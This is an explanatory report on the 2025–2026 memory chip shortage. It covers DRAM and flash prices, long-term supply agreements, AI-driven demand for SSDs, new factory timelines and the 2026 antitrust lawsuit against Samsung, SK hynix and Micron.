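Suppliers often demand 25 to 30 percent of the purchase cost in advance, according to *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Micron's terms appear easier, since its $22 billion in security was 22 percent of the minimum revenue from the agreements and a smaller share of the revenue it expects.

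### How much have the manufacturers really sold?

Han reported on October 19 in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026) that memory makers had committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under agreements lasting three to five years. The manufacturers' own figures are mostly lower. SK hynix put its share at more than 50 percent for 2027 and 2028 and intends to keep it around that level. Micron was aiming for about half of its revenue or more. Only Samsung's target goes as high as 70 percent, with a range of 60 to 70 percent of capacity by 2030, according to Faisal.

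SK hynix's claim to have sold out through 2029 is weaker than it sounds because, on the October call, the company counted demand it was still discussing with customers as well as the volume in signed agreements, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. It had signed agreements with 14 customers. It told analysts it would use its remaining capacity flexibly as the market changed, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. SK hynix therefore still had up to half of its 2027 capacity to allocate, although it said the customers still in talks had concrete purchase plans and were very likely to buy.

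Even so, customers were planning much further ahead than before. A year earlier, SK hynix had said its memory was "virtually sold out" only through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) also includes Samsung, stating in its headline that both companies are sold out until 2029. Faisal cites a more cautious Korean report that most of Samsung's capacity for 2027 to 2029 was under contract.

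Micron's "$150 billion presold" is an accounting figure called remaining performance obligations. Micron calculates it from the smallest volumes and lowest prices that its agreements allow, and S&P Global (2026) describes the earlier figure of $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron can enforce. Faisal reports that by November the company had 26 agreements and the minimum had reached about $150 billion. Customers have not paid that money yet. Spread over the period to the end of 2030, it comes to about $35 billion a year, less than Micron's revenue in the summer quarter of 2026. The figure looks small because it is based on floor prices, which makes it a better guide to how Micron would fare in a slump than to how much of its output is already committed.

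Mehrotra said in November that Micron had sold 75 percent of its 2027 supply, which is a better measure of that. The figure covers a single year and may include shorter contracts, so it can be higher than the share under long-term agreements.

The August report that customers had committed to almost all 2027 output was close to the truth for HBM, at least by the autumn. SK hynix had finished negotiating its 2027 HBM volumes and prices, Samsung had sold its 2027 supply, and Micron had contracts for most of its own, as 박 reported on October 1. For other DRAM, the report overstated the commitments, unless it counted deals still under negotiation. Three months later, Micron still had a quarter of its 2027 supply left to sell.

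### Did supply fall by 30 to 50 percent?

In late October 2026, Han reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two to three quarters. This almost certainly refers to deliveries to some buyers, not to total output.

In June, Micron expected the industry to ship 20 to 25 percent more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. In October, SK hynix expected that the DRAM demand the market could meet would grow by around 25 percent in 2027. That growth would be nearly impossible if the largest producers cut their output by a third or more for half the year.

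Micron's revenue forecast also suggests that it did not plan to ship 30 percent fewer bits. It expected revenue of $61.5 billion for September to November 2026, 13 percent more than in the previous quarter. To reach that with 30 percent fewer bits, its average price would have had to rise by 62 percent, far more than TrendForce was forecasting for either DRAM or flash.

Buyers without priority can lose 30 to 50 percent of their supply while total output stays the same. Suppose contract customers take 60 of every 100 chips and everyone else takes 40. If the contract customers' share rises to 75, everyone else gets 25, which is 37.5 percent less than before.

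According to 蘇, TrendForce reported in its October outlook that manufacturers delivered the quantities they had agreed with PC and module makers each quarter of 2026, but that PC memory supply could shrink in 2027 as they moved more capacity to servers. PC makers therefore kept buying through the fourth quarter, even though expensive components were hurting laptop sales. Phone makers' allocations were also tight.

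Even favored customers get less memory than they want, and some have responded by using less in each product. Micron said in June that server buyers had accepted less memory in each machine than they would otherwise have chosen so that they could build more machines. Some HBM customers considered stacks of eight DRAM chips instead of twelve, which would turn 96 chips into twelve stacks rather than eight. SK hynix said customers wanted more stacks so that they could build more AI processors.

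Buyers without firm contracts have fewer options. According to Faisal, some companies have set up procurement "war rooms", sent executives to Seoul to plead for chips or posted staff near Samsung's factories to check on deliveries every day. Others have searched for memory on eBay. Even an agreement does not always help a small customer. The laptop maker Framework said suppliers had pulled out of their agreements with it.

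## Why did solid-state drives run short as well?

Solid-state drives (SSDs) ran short because AI data centers needed more storage when hard disks were selling out and flash makers had already cut production. Flash contract prices roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. By November 2026 the flash market was weakening, although DRAM prices were still rising.

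### What AI data centers store on flash

Training a model requires huge collections of text, images and video. Cloud providers keep much of this data on hard disks, which cost less per terabyte than SSDs, according to Heise's *WD and Seagate confirm*. But a hard disk has to move a mechanical arm to reach each piece of data, so it reads scattered files slowly. Data centers copy the data they are using to SSDs so that slow reads don't leave expensive AI chips idle.

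During training, the system also saves checkpoints, copies of the model's full state, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. A checkpoint typically holds each weight and two running averages for it, at four bytes per number. That comes to 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights and 24 TB for one with 2 trillion.

Models also use flash after training. A company's chatbot can answer questions about internal documents because software has converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then looks for the vectors closest to the question's. If each vector has 1,024 numbers of four bytes each, the vectors for a billion passages take up about 4 TB, not counting the text.

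A newer use of SSDs is storing key-value caches, the intermediate results that a language model keeps for each conversation. Nvidia's CMX design moves these caches from faster memory to SSDs, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (September 9, 2026). A fast SSD reads about 14 GB per second, so it could load the 22 GB cache of a long session with Microsoft's Deep Research agent in 1.6 seconds. Recalculating that cache for a model like Llama 3 70B would take an H100 almost 10 seconds, even at its full rated speed.

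Suppliers were still launching products for this purpose in September 2026, so it can explain little of the shortage a year earlier, though it may matter more from now on. In October 2026, 蘇 reported TrendForce's view that cloud providers were buying enterprise SSDs mainly to run AI models rather than to train them, and that agents were multiplying the data needed for retrieval and caching. TrendForce expected demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026.

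### The hard disk shortage

According to TrendForce, buyers in mid-September 2025 were waiting up to 52 weeks for nearline hard disks, the high-capacity disks that data centers use for bulk storage. Western Digital and Seagate, two of the largest disk makers, then sold nearly all their 2026 output. By July 2026, Seagate had allocated most of its nearline capacity into 2028, according to ITPro's *AI helps Seagate sell out of exabyte hard drives*. Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the capacity Seagate shipped.

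When cloud providers could not get hard disks, they ordered SSDs instead. Even a small shift from disks to SSDs can greatly increase demand for flash. Suppose data centers want 100 units of storage, 80 on disks and 20 on flash. If they cannot get 5 percent of the disks, they need 4 more units of flash, an increase of 20 percent.

Buyers mostly wanted drives with quad-level cells (QLC), which cost less per terabyte because each cell stores four bits, compared with three in a triple-level cell (TLC). QLC flash is slower to write and wears out sooner, but this matters little for data that is written once and read many times. In *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25* (2025), TrendForce noted growing demand for drives of more than 120 TB, nearly three times the capacity of the 44 TB hard disks that Seagate was testing with customers in 2026. According to TrendForce's *2026 NAND Flash*, manufacturing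 defects and lengthy customer testing kept makers from quickly increasing supply of the largest drives.

In November 2025, Tech Wire Asia (2025) quoted Wallace Kou, head of the SSD controller chip maker Silicon Motion, as saying that severe shortages of hard disks, DRAM, HBM and flash had never happened at the same time.

### Why SSDs also need DRAM

An SSD cannot overwrite flash in place, so its controller writes new data to an empty area and keeps a table of where everything is. Most enterprise drives hold this table in DRAM because the controller consults it for every read. Each entry takes about 4 bytes and traditionally covers 4 KB of data, so a drive needs roughly 1 GB of DRAM per terabyte of flash, or about 120 GB for a 120 TB drive. Makers of large QLC drives often have each entry cover 16 KB instead, which reduces this to about 30 GB.

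The flash shortage therefore made the DRAM shortage worse. Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, linked the shortage of enterprise SSDs to a 14 percent rise in the benchmark DDR4 chip's contract price in July 2026. In October, 蘇 reported that SSD makers were the main source of new demand for consumer DRAM because the outlook for QLC drives had improved.

### Production cuts and the move to DRAM

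Flash prices fell for four months in a row from September 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily. Manufacturers responded by cutting production and selling off inventory in the first half of 2025. This brought the market back into balance but left little stock for the surge in orders that autumn. Some factories were also producing less while they upgraded their lines.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both DRAM and flash, so they could favor whichever was more profitable. In late 2025, Computer Weekly reported that Samsung and SK hynix were dismantling flash production lines to install DRAM lines. In February 2026, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* found that manufacturers were still moving lines to DRAM, even though flash orders far exceeded what they could produce. Kioxia and SanDisk, two other large flash makers, do not make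 DRAM, so they could not switch.

Manufacturers gave enterprise SSDs priority for the remaining flash capacity. Phone storage (eMMC and UFS) competes for some of the same capacity but earns much lower margins, and in the second quarter of 2026 it had the worst shortage of any flash product, according to TrendForce. Manufacturers gave the lowest priority to unpackaged chips for the makers of memory cards and USB drives.

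### Flash prices from 2025 to 2027

The table shows TrendForce's figures for flash contract prices as a whole, compared with the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Later forecast or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 5–10% (September) | – |
| First, 2026 | 33–38% | 55–60% (February) |
| Second, 2026 | 70–75% (March) | – |
| Third, 2026 | – | 13–18% (October) |
| Fourth, 2026 | 15–20% (October) | 8–13% (November) |
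| First, 2027 | – | Fall of 0–5% (November) |

The first forecast was soon out of date. Enterprise SSD prices rose by 15 to 35 percent in autumn 2025, though some reports later presented this increase as news from August 2026. 3DTested attributed the top of that range to Samsung, which raised its server SSD prices by up to 35 percent. In November 2025, TrendForce's *(Revised) Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025) reported rush orders and much higher contract prices for the fourth quarter.

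TrendForce forecast that enterprise SSD prices would rise by 53 to 58 percent in the first quarter of 2026, a record increase at the time. The second-quarter forecast for all flash was even higher, and the manufacturers' results are consistent with it. The combined revenue of the five largest listed flash makers rose 77 percent from the previous quarter, according to DRAMeXchange's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

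Compounding the first three quarterly changes of 2026 puts flash prices in the third quarter at 3.0 to 3.3 times their level in the last quarter of 2025. Conventional DRAM prices rose slightly more, to 3.4 to 3.8 times their earlier level. If all flash rose by 15 to 35 percent in the last quarter of 2025, as enterprise SSDs did, flash prices in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.4 to 4.5 times those of a year earlier.

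### Why one old chip rose almost ninefold

The average contract price of a 128Gb MLC flash chip rose from $3.42 in August 2025 to $30.48 in August 2026, according to InternetUA. That is 8.9 times as much, and the multiple for flash as a whole was about half that or less.

MLC (multi-level cell) is an older type of flash that stores two bits per cell. This version holds 16 GB and is used in memory cards and USB drives. Much like the 8Gb DDR4 chip in DRAM statistics, it serves as a benchmark for flash, with a long price history but a shrinking market.

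Like DDR4, MLC flash became scarce partly because manufacturers were abandoning it. In August 2025, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Contract Price Aug. 2025* (2025) reported that Samsung was leaving the consumer MLC market to concentrate on cars and industrial equipment. Customers with older designs could not easily switch to newer flash, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026). In July 2026, contract prices for mainstream TLC and QLC chips were flat, while MLC prices still rose slightly (TrendForce's *NAND Flash Wafer Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026)).

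MLC flash now costs far more per gigabyte than the flash in a modern SSD. The benchmark MLC chip cost $28.20 in November 2026, or $1.76 per gigabyte. A mainstream 1Tb chip, which holds 128 GB, cost $24.90 on the spot market, or about $0.19 per gigabyte, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026).

The wholesale price of a mainstream 1Tb TLC chip also rose, from $4.80 in the summer of 2025 to $10.70 late that year, according to Computer Weekly. TechSpot's 1Tb price, if comparable, was 5.2 times the summer 2025 level even after falling 19 percent in a quarter. Open-market prices probably rose more than the average price across all flash contracts, as they did for DRAM.

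### Why flash is likely to recover sooner than DRAM

Flash has more large manufacturers than DRAM. The table gives their revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The shares for SK hynix, Micron and SanDisk are calculated from a market total of about $79 billion, which is implied by DRAMeXchange's figures.

| Manufacturer | Flash revenue | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $23.1 billion | 29% |
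| SK hynix (with its subsidiary Solidigm) | $14.3 billion | 18% |
| Micron | $11.9 billion | 15% |
| Kioxia | $10.7 billion | 14% |
| SanDisk | $9.0 billion | 11% |

The three largest flash makers had 62 percent of their market, compared with 87 percent for the three largest DRAM makers in the following quarter. DRAMeXchange's ranking leaves out Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which is not publicly listed. Counterpoint estimated that YMTC shipped 14 percent of the world's flash bits that quarter, enough for third place by volume (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). TrendForce found that YMTC had recently become more flexible on price.

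Flash makers can also increase output more easily. They can stack more layers of cells on each chip or switch from three bits per cell to four, and flash has no mass-market equivalent of HBM, which uses three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected flash supply to grow by 25 to 30 percent in 2027. In March, TrendForce had thought significant new capacity unlikely before late 2027 or 2028.

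Demand is weakening at the same time. PC makers have cut the storage in their mainstream laptops, which reduces flash sales even if laptop sales hold up. Chinese cloud providers have reduced their SSD orders for 2027 because they cannot get enough AI chips, already have large inventories and are competing fiercely on the price of AI services. They also cut some server DRAM orders, but North American companies took up much of that supply, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). North American companies ordered more SSDs as well, but not enough to offset the Chinese cuts.

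By early November, suppliers were saying that flash prices could not rise any further, according to Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*. That month the contract price of the benchmark MLC chip fell 8 percent, its first drop in 23 months, according to Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). TrendForce expects flash contract prices overall to fall slightly in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for every type of flash to be falling from the second quarter. In its main forecast, conventional DRAM prices do not fall broadly until early 2028.

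TrendForce changed its flash forecast quickly, so it may change it again. Yicai's *集邦咨询：2027年下半年NAND Flash供给将趋向宽松 价格可能面临修正压力* (2026) reported that, as recently as July 2026, the firm expected supply to loosen only in the second half of 2027. Evertiq says much depends on how fast Chinese cloud providers use up their inventories and whether China's restrictions on buying foreign AI chips change.

Goldman Sachs predicts that average flash prices at SK hynix and Samsung will be 20 to 22 percent higher in 2027 than in 2026. This is compatible with TrendForce's forecast of falling prices, because the 2026 average includes the much lower prices at the start of the year. If flash prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts through the first quarter of 2027 and then kept falling by 2.5 percent a quarter, the 2027 average would still be about 20 percent higher than the 2026 average.

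## Why have manufacturers not made more?

Manufacturers could not have made much more memory in 2026, because a new factory takes several years to build and equip, and they had chosen to cut investment during the slump of 2023. In a lawsuit, buyers in California accuse the three largest makers of restricting supply together.

### How long a new factory takes

Land, power, water and permits can take longer than the construction itself. SK hynix announced its site at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019 and broke ground on the first factory there in February 2025. The remaining steps overlap, and their length varies widely:

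| Step | What happens | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Contractors put up the shell and the heavy floors that protect the machines from vibration | 12–24 months |
| Clean room | They add air filters and pipes for gases and very pure water | 6–12 months |
| Equipment | Suppliers deliver, connect and calibrate hundreds of machines, often ordered a year ahead | 6–12 months |
| Trial production | Engineers run test wafers, each of which spends about three months in the factory, and correct defects | 3–9 months |
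| Customer approval | Buyers test samples in their own products | 3–9 months |

Building on an existing site is faster. SK hynix decided in April 2024 to build M15X, a factory at its Cheongju site, and opened the clean room in October 2025. In January 2026 it planned to start the first wafers in February, 22 months after the decision. At that pace, a factory approved in September 2025, when the shortage was becoming obvious, would start its first wafers in July 2027.

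Even with a finished building, adding capacity can take more than a year. In January 2026 Micron agreed to buy a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from PSMC, including its clean room. Micron did not expect significant DRAM output there until the second half of 2027, because it had to install its own equipment.

Manufacturers can expand sooner by adding machines to empty clean room space or by upgrading existing lines. An upgrade makes the memory cells smaller, so each wafer holds more bits, but the line produces less while engineers change the equipment. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) found that the major suppliers were expanding through such upgrades. These upgrades bring much smaller gains than they once did because density now grows slowly.

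### The main projects

The companies gave the dates in this table between November 2025 and January 2026.

| Project | Announced cost | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, M15X, Cheongju | More than 20 trillion won in the long term | First wafers started in February 2026 |
| SK hynix, first Yongin factory | 9.4 trillion won in the original 2024 plan | Opening in February 2027, three months early |
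| Micron, first new factory in Boise, Idaho | Part of a US program of about $200 billion | First finished wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo | $1.8 billion for the site | Significant output from the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, P5, Pyeongtaek | Part of the Samsung group's five-year plan for 450 trillion won | Operation in 2028 |
| Micron, second new factory in Boise | Part of the same US program | Operation by the end of 2028 |
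| Micron, New York | Up to $100 billion for as many as four factories | Supply from about 2030 |

The costs are hard to compare. Some cover a building, others include decades of equipment, and Samsung's total includes other businesses.

*Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Samsung, SK hynix and South Korea's president announced the country's largest chip expansion plan so far. The 800 trillion won in the title is about $550 billion at 1,450 won to the dollar. Factories still being planned cannot relieve the present shortage.

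In November 2026 Counterpoint expected the main new factories to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The buildings could still open in 2027, because installing equipment and running trial production come afterward.

### Did a loss of helium reduce output?

Memory factories use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, and Korean chip factories had lost this source, according to reports in 2026.

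Shipment figures show no fall in output from a lack of helium. Samsung makes its DRAM in South Korea, so a serious shortage should have affected it more than Micron, which has no DRAM factories there. Yet Samsung's bit shipments grew faster than SK hynix's or Micron's in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq. The weight of Korean DRAM exports in the first 20 days of August was also about 21 percent higher than a year earlier.

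Shipments can include chips from stock, but suppliers had very little stock left by then. The loss may still have raised costs or prevented a slightly larger increase. It cannot have started the shortage, which began in 2025.

### What the shortage earns the manufacturers

The three largest DRAM makers' combined DRAM revenue rose from $37.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $167.9 billion a year later. The table combines figures from TrendForce, Evertiq and 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026), all based on TrendForce's rankings.

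| Manufacturer | Revenue, third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Market share, third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $13.5 billion | $60.98 billion | $72.8 billion | 32.6% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $13.75 billion | $38.59 billion | $55.34 billion | 33.2% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $10.65 billion | $36.0 billion | $39.75 billion | 25.7% | 20.6% |
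| All makers | $41.4 billion | $154.7 billion | $192.6 billion | 100% | 100% |

Smaller makers' DRAM revenue grew even faster. Nanya, which makes older types of chips, increased its DRAM revenue 6.7-fold over the same year, from $627 million to $4.18 billion.

Most of the extra revenue came from higher prices, so profits rose faster than sales. SK hynix's operating margin was 58 percent in the last quarter of 2025, before the largest price increases. By the summer of 2026, the margin at Micron's phone and PC unit had reached 88 percent.

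The three companies can afford far more factories than they are building. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that they will make about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, and $1.3 trillion in free cash flow, the cash left after investment and other costs. About $300 billion of that cash would come in 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous ten years combined.

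Forecasts for the whole memory market, including flash, have risen just as quickly. In June, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body that collects chipmakers' sales data, predicted that memory sales would grow by around 250 percent in 2026 (*Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). In August, the Ukrainian site Finance.ua reported what is evidently the same forecast in dollars, a rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $803.9 billion in 2026.

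WSTS then raised its 2026 forecast for memory to $1.02 trillion on December 1, 344.8 percent more than in 2025, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Memory accounts for about $216 billion of the $292 billion that WSTS added to its forecast for all chips. WSTS expects memory sales of more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). In August, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast $837.3 billion for 2026, close to the earlier WSTS figure, and $1,075.5 billion for 2027.

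### Why a manufacturer might hold back on its own

In 2023 SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won on revenue of 32.8 trillion. Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won, and Micron had a net loss of $5.8 billion on revenue of $15.5 billion in its 2023 financial year. A memory factory costs almost as much to own when it runs at half capacity, so manufacturers keep producing in a slump as long as the price covers materials and power. Prices can then stay below the full cost of production for a year or more.

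The companies cut investment in response. SK hynix reduced its spending for 2023 by more than half. Samsung stopped early work on its P5 factory at the beginning of 2024 and resumed it in November 2025. Without that pause of nearly two years, the factory might have opened in 2026 instead of 2028, as now planned. P5 is the clearest case of a company's decision, rather than construction time, limiting today's supply.

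A large manufacturer also has a reason for restraint in a boom, because extra output lowers the price of everything it already sells. A company with 40 percent of the market that increases its output by 10 percent increases total supply by 4 percent. Whether its revenue rises depends on how far the price falls:

Revenue after ÷ before = (1 + g) × (1 + s × g)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Here *g* is the growth in the company's output and *s* is its market share. The table applies this to a 10 percent expansion, assuming competitors do not change their output. It uses shares of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a stand-in for shares of volume. CXMT's 9 percent share is Counterpoint's figure.

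| Manufacturer | Share | Change in revenue at elasticity −0.2 | At −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | −8.6% | +2.1% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | −4.5% | +3.9% |
| Micron | 20.6% | −0.7% | +5.6% |
| CXMT | 9% | +5.2% | +8.0% |

A company that expands slightly on its own gains revenue only if its market share is smaller than the price elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign. At an elasticity of −0.2, the threshold is a 20% share. All three large makers are above it and would lose revenue by expanding alone, so their profits would fall even if the extra chips cost nothing to make. Each could reach this conclusion without speaking to a competitor. CXMT is below the threshold and would gain revenue. Its expansion fits this pattern, although the Chinese company also has political reasons to grow.

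Manufacturers may still choose to expand despite this calculation. Buyers adjust more over several years than over one quarter, so the second set of results is a better guide to a decision about a factory. In those results, every company gains revenue by expanding, before subtracting costs. If a manufacturer expects its competitors to expand anyway, it does less to protect the price by holding back, and it loses market share. Because each company's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, the industry has tended to invest too much in booms and too little in slumps.

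Manufacturers also risk expanding too late. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). A manufacturer that approved a factory at a new site in late 2026 could reach full production just as prices fell.

Long-term agreements reduce this risk because customers promise to pay for future output. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that Samsung told investors it had finalized agreements with its five largest data center customers and hoped for a more stable business. Burke and colleagues object that manufacturers are trying to abolish the periods of low prices that used to benefit consumers. This is a fair worry for buyers without contracts, but the agreements also make it safer to build factories. Their effect on supply depends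 on how much capacity manufacturers add beyond the volumes they have promised.

### The price-fixing cartel of 1998 to 2002

DRAM makers have broken the law before. In 2002 the US Justice Department began to investigate whether they had agreed on the prices they charged large computer makers such as Dell and Apple. Four companies pleaded guilty and paid $729 million in criminal fines:

| Company | Year of plea agreement | Fine |
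|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | 2005 | $185 million |
| Samsung | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida (later bought by Micron) | 2006 | $84 million |

Several managers went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for fixing prices between 1998 and 2002.

TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty. Micron took part in the cartel but avoided prosecution by cooperating under the Justice Department's leniency program. The European Commission also gave it immunity from a fine.

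Investigators in that case had evidence that employees told competitors what they planned to charge particular customers. Later plaintiffs have had to rely on indirect evidence. In a suit first filed in 2018, buyers accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. The trial court found that the buyers had adequately alleged parallel supply cuts but had not shown sufficient signs of a conspiracy, according to the order published by FindLaw. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in 2022.

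American law allows competitors to watch each other and make the same decision, which lawyers call conscious parallelism, but forbids them to agree to restrict supply. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore point to "plus factors", additional facts that make an agreement plausible and not merely possible (Paul, Weiss, 2022). In a related 2021 ruling, Judge Jeffrey White concluded that the DRAM makers formed a legal oligopoly (Daily Journal, *Chip manufacturers didn’t collude to fix prices, US judge rules*, 2021).

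### The lawsuit of 2026

On June 25, 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five states sued the same three companies in California. The plaintiffs say the companies cut production from late 2022, moved capacity to HBM, abandoned DDR4 together and then failed to expand while prices rose 697 percent in 18 months. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) gives the fullest account of the case.

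A rise of 697 percent, or almost eightfold, is plausible for a single product. The contract price of the benchmark DDR4 chip, for example, rose from $1.70 in September 2024 to about $13 in March 2026. The average price of all DRAM rose much less.

The companies asked the court in September to dismiss the suit, calling it a "repackaged version" of the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. They argued that booming AI demand was the obvious explanation for their conduct. Judge Noël Wise denied the request on November 14. She had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so her decision is not a finding that the companies colluded.

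She agreed with the companies on several points. She did not find the move to HBM suspicious in itself, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. She gave no weight to meetings at industry conferences and found the companies' public statements to investors no more suspicious than those in the earlier case. She also set aside the claims about DDR3 because Micron had kept making it.

The plaintiffs persuaded her on other points, and some of these are stronger than others:

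- **The exit from DDR4.** All three companies decided to leave within one quarter, in the spring of 2025, and the judge found that they had offered no adequate reason. But the benchmark DDR4 chip had begun the year at only $1.35, so each company had a reason to prefer other products. The timing is harder to explain than the decision.
- **Long-term HBM contracts.** The judge thought it doubtful that a company would commit capacity to HBM, and refuse similar contracts for conventional DRAM, without an agreement. Micron sold its 2026 HBM output in 2025, when its cloud memory unit was still much more profitable than its phone and PC unit. By the summer of 2026 it was also signing long-term contracts for conventional DRAM.
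- **Delayed factories.** The plaintiffs say that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new plants. Samsung's pause at P5 began when the company was recovering from a record loss, so fear of another slump could explain it.
- **Questions to customers.** In January 2026 all three companies allegedly adopted nearly identical questions about how customers would use the DRAM they ordered. The judge wrote that these "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy".

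The questionnaires are the hardest evidence for the manufacturers to explain. The judge noted that they appeared years after the AI boom began, but the shortage began only in the second half of 2025. A manufacturer that suspects customers of double ordering also has good reason to ask what the chips are for. This explains why the manufacturers asked the questions when they did, but not why the wording was nearly identical. One company could have obtained another's form from a shared customer and copied it, or the companies could have exchanged it directly.

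According to TechSpot, the plaintiffs also argue that in a competitive market at least one company would have increased output and forced the others to follow. This argument is weak for 2026, because no company could have opened a factory quickly enough, but it is stronger for the investment decisions of 2023 and 2024.

On July 15, 2026, Korean prosecutors raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing of memory-interface chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). The three companies' products include the register chips on server modules. Memory-interface chips are a different product from DRAM, so evidence against these companies would not show that the DRAM makers colluded.

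### What evidence would settle the question?

High prices, large profits and slow growth in output are compatible with a physical limit, with separate caution and with a conspiracy. The companies' internal records would be more informative:

| Evidence | If they could not expand | If each held back separately | If they agreed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rooms and equipment | Full, with new machines on order | Usable space left empty, or projects paused | The same as for separate restraint |
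| Investment papers | Managers approve projects but cannot finish them sooner | Managers reject projects because of their own forecasts | Managers rely on private assurances about competitors |
| Reaction when a competitor expands | No change, because everyone is already building | Others speed up to protect their share | Others complain or retaliate |
| Contacts between companies | Nothing about future output | Only public information | Private exchanges about output, products or customers |

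Physical limits explain the public evidence from late 2025 onward better than a continuing agreement to restrict capacity does. SK hynix brought forward the opening at Yongin, Micron moved its first wafers in Idaho from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year, and Samsung restarted P5. TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026 as manufacturers added capacity and upgraded their lines, according to 박.

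Samsung's share of market revenue rose by about 5 percentage points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while SK hynix's and Micron's shares each fell by about 5. Cartels often try to keep shares stable, so the change suggests competition, but it also partly reflects differences in products and contract prices.

Each company's own caution after heavy losses is enough to explain the weak investment in 2023 and 2024. That does not rule out an agreement, and the public record contains little about what the companies told each other in those years. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question managers under oath. The companies' formal answers are due on December 7, 2026, and the first conference to plan the case is on January 12, 2027.

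## What has the shortage done to phones, computers and other products?

Phone and PC shipments will each fall about 14 percent from 2025 to 2026, according to forecasts that the market research firm IDC published on December 2, 2026. Cheap models are disappearing fastest because memory now makes up more than half the cost of their parts.

### Memory's share of a device's cost

The industry calls the total cost of a device's parts its bill of materials. The effect of a rise in memory prices depends on the share that memory had before:

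New parts cost ÷ old parts cost = 1 + memory's old share × (memory price multiple − 1)

Memory rose from 20 percent of the cost of a low-end phone's parts in the third quarter of 2025 to 54 percent a year later, according to Counterpoint estimates cited in 황's *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* (2026). If the cost of the other parts didn't change, memory must have become 4.7 times as expensive, and the parts as a whole 74 percent more expensive (1 + 0.2 × 3.7 = 1.74). IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) similarly puts the rise in phone makers' memory costs at about 350 percent, or 4.5-fold. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) reports that the parts of a low-end phone already cost 70 percent more in the second quarter than a year earlier.

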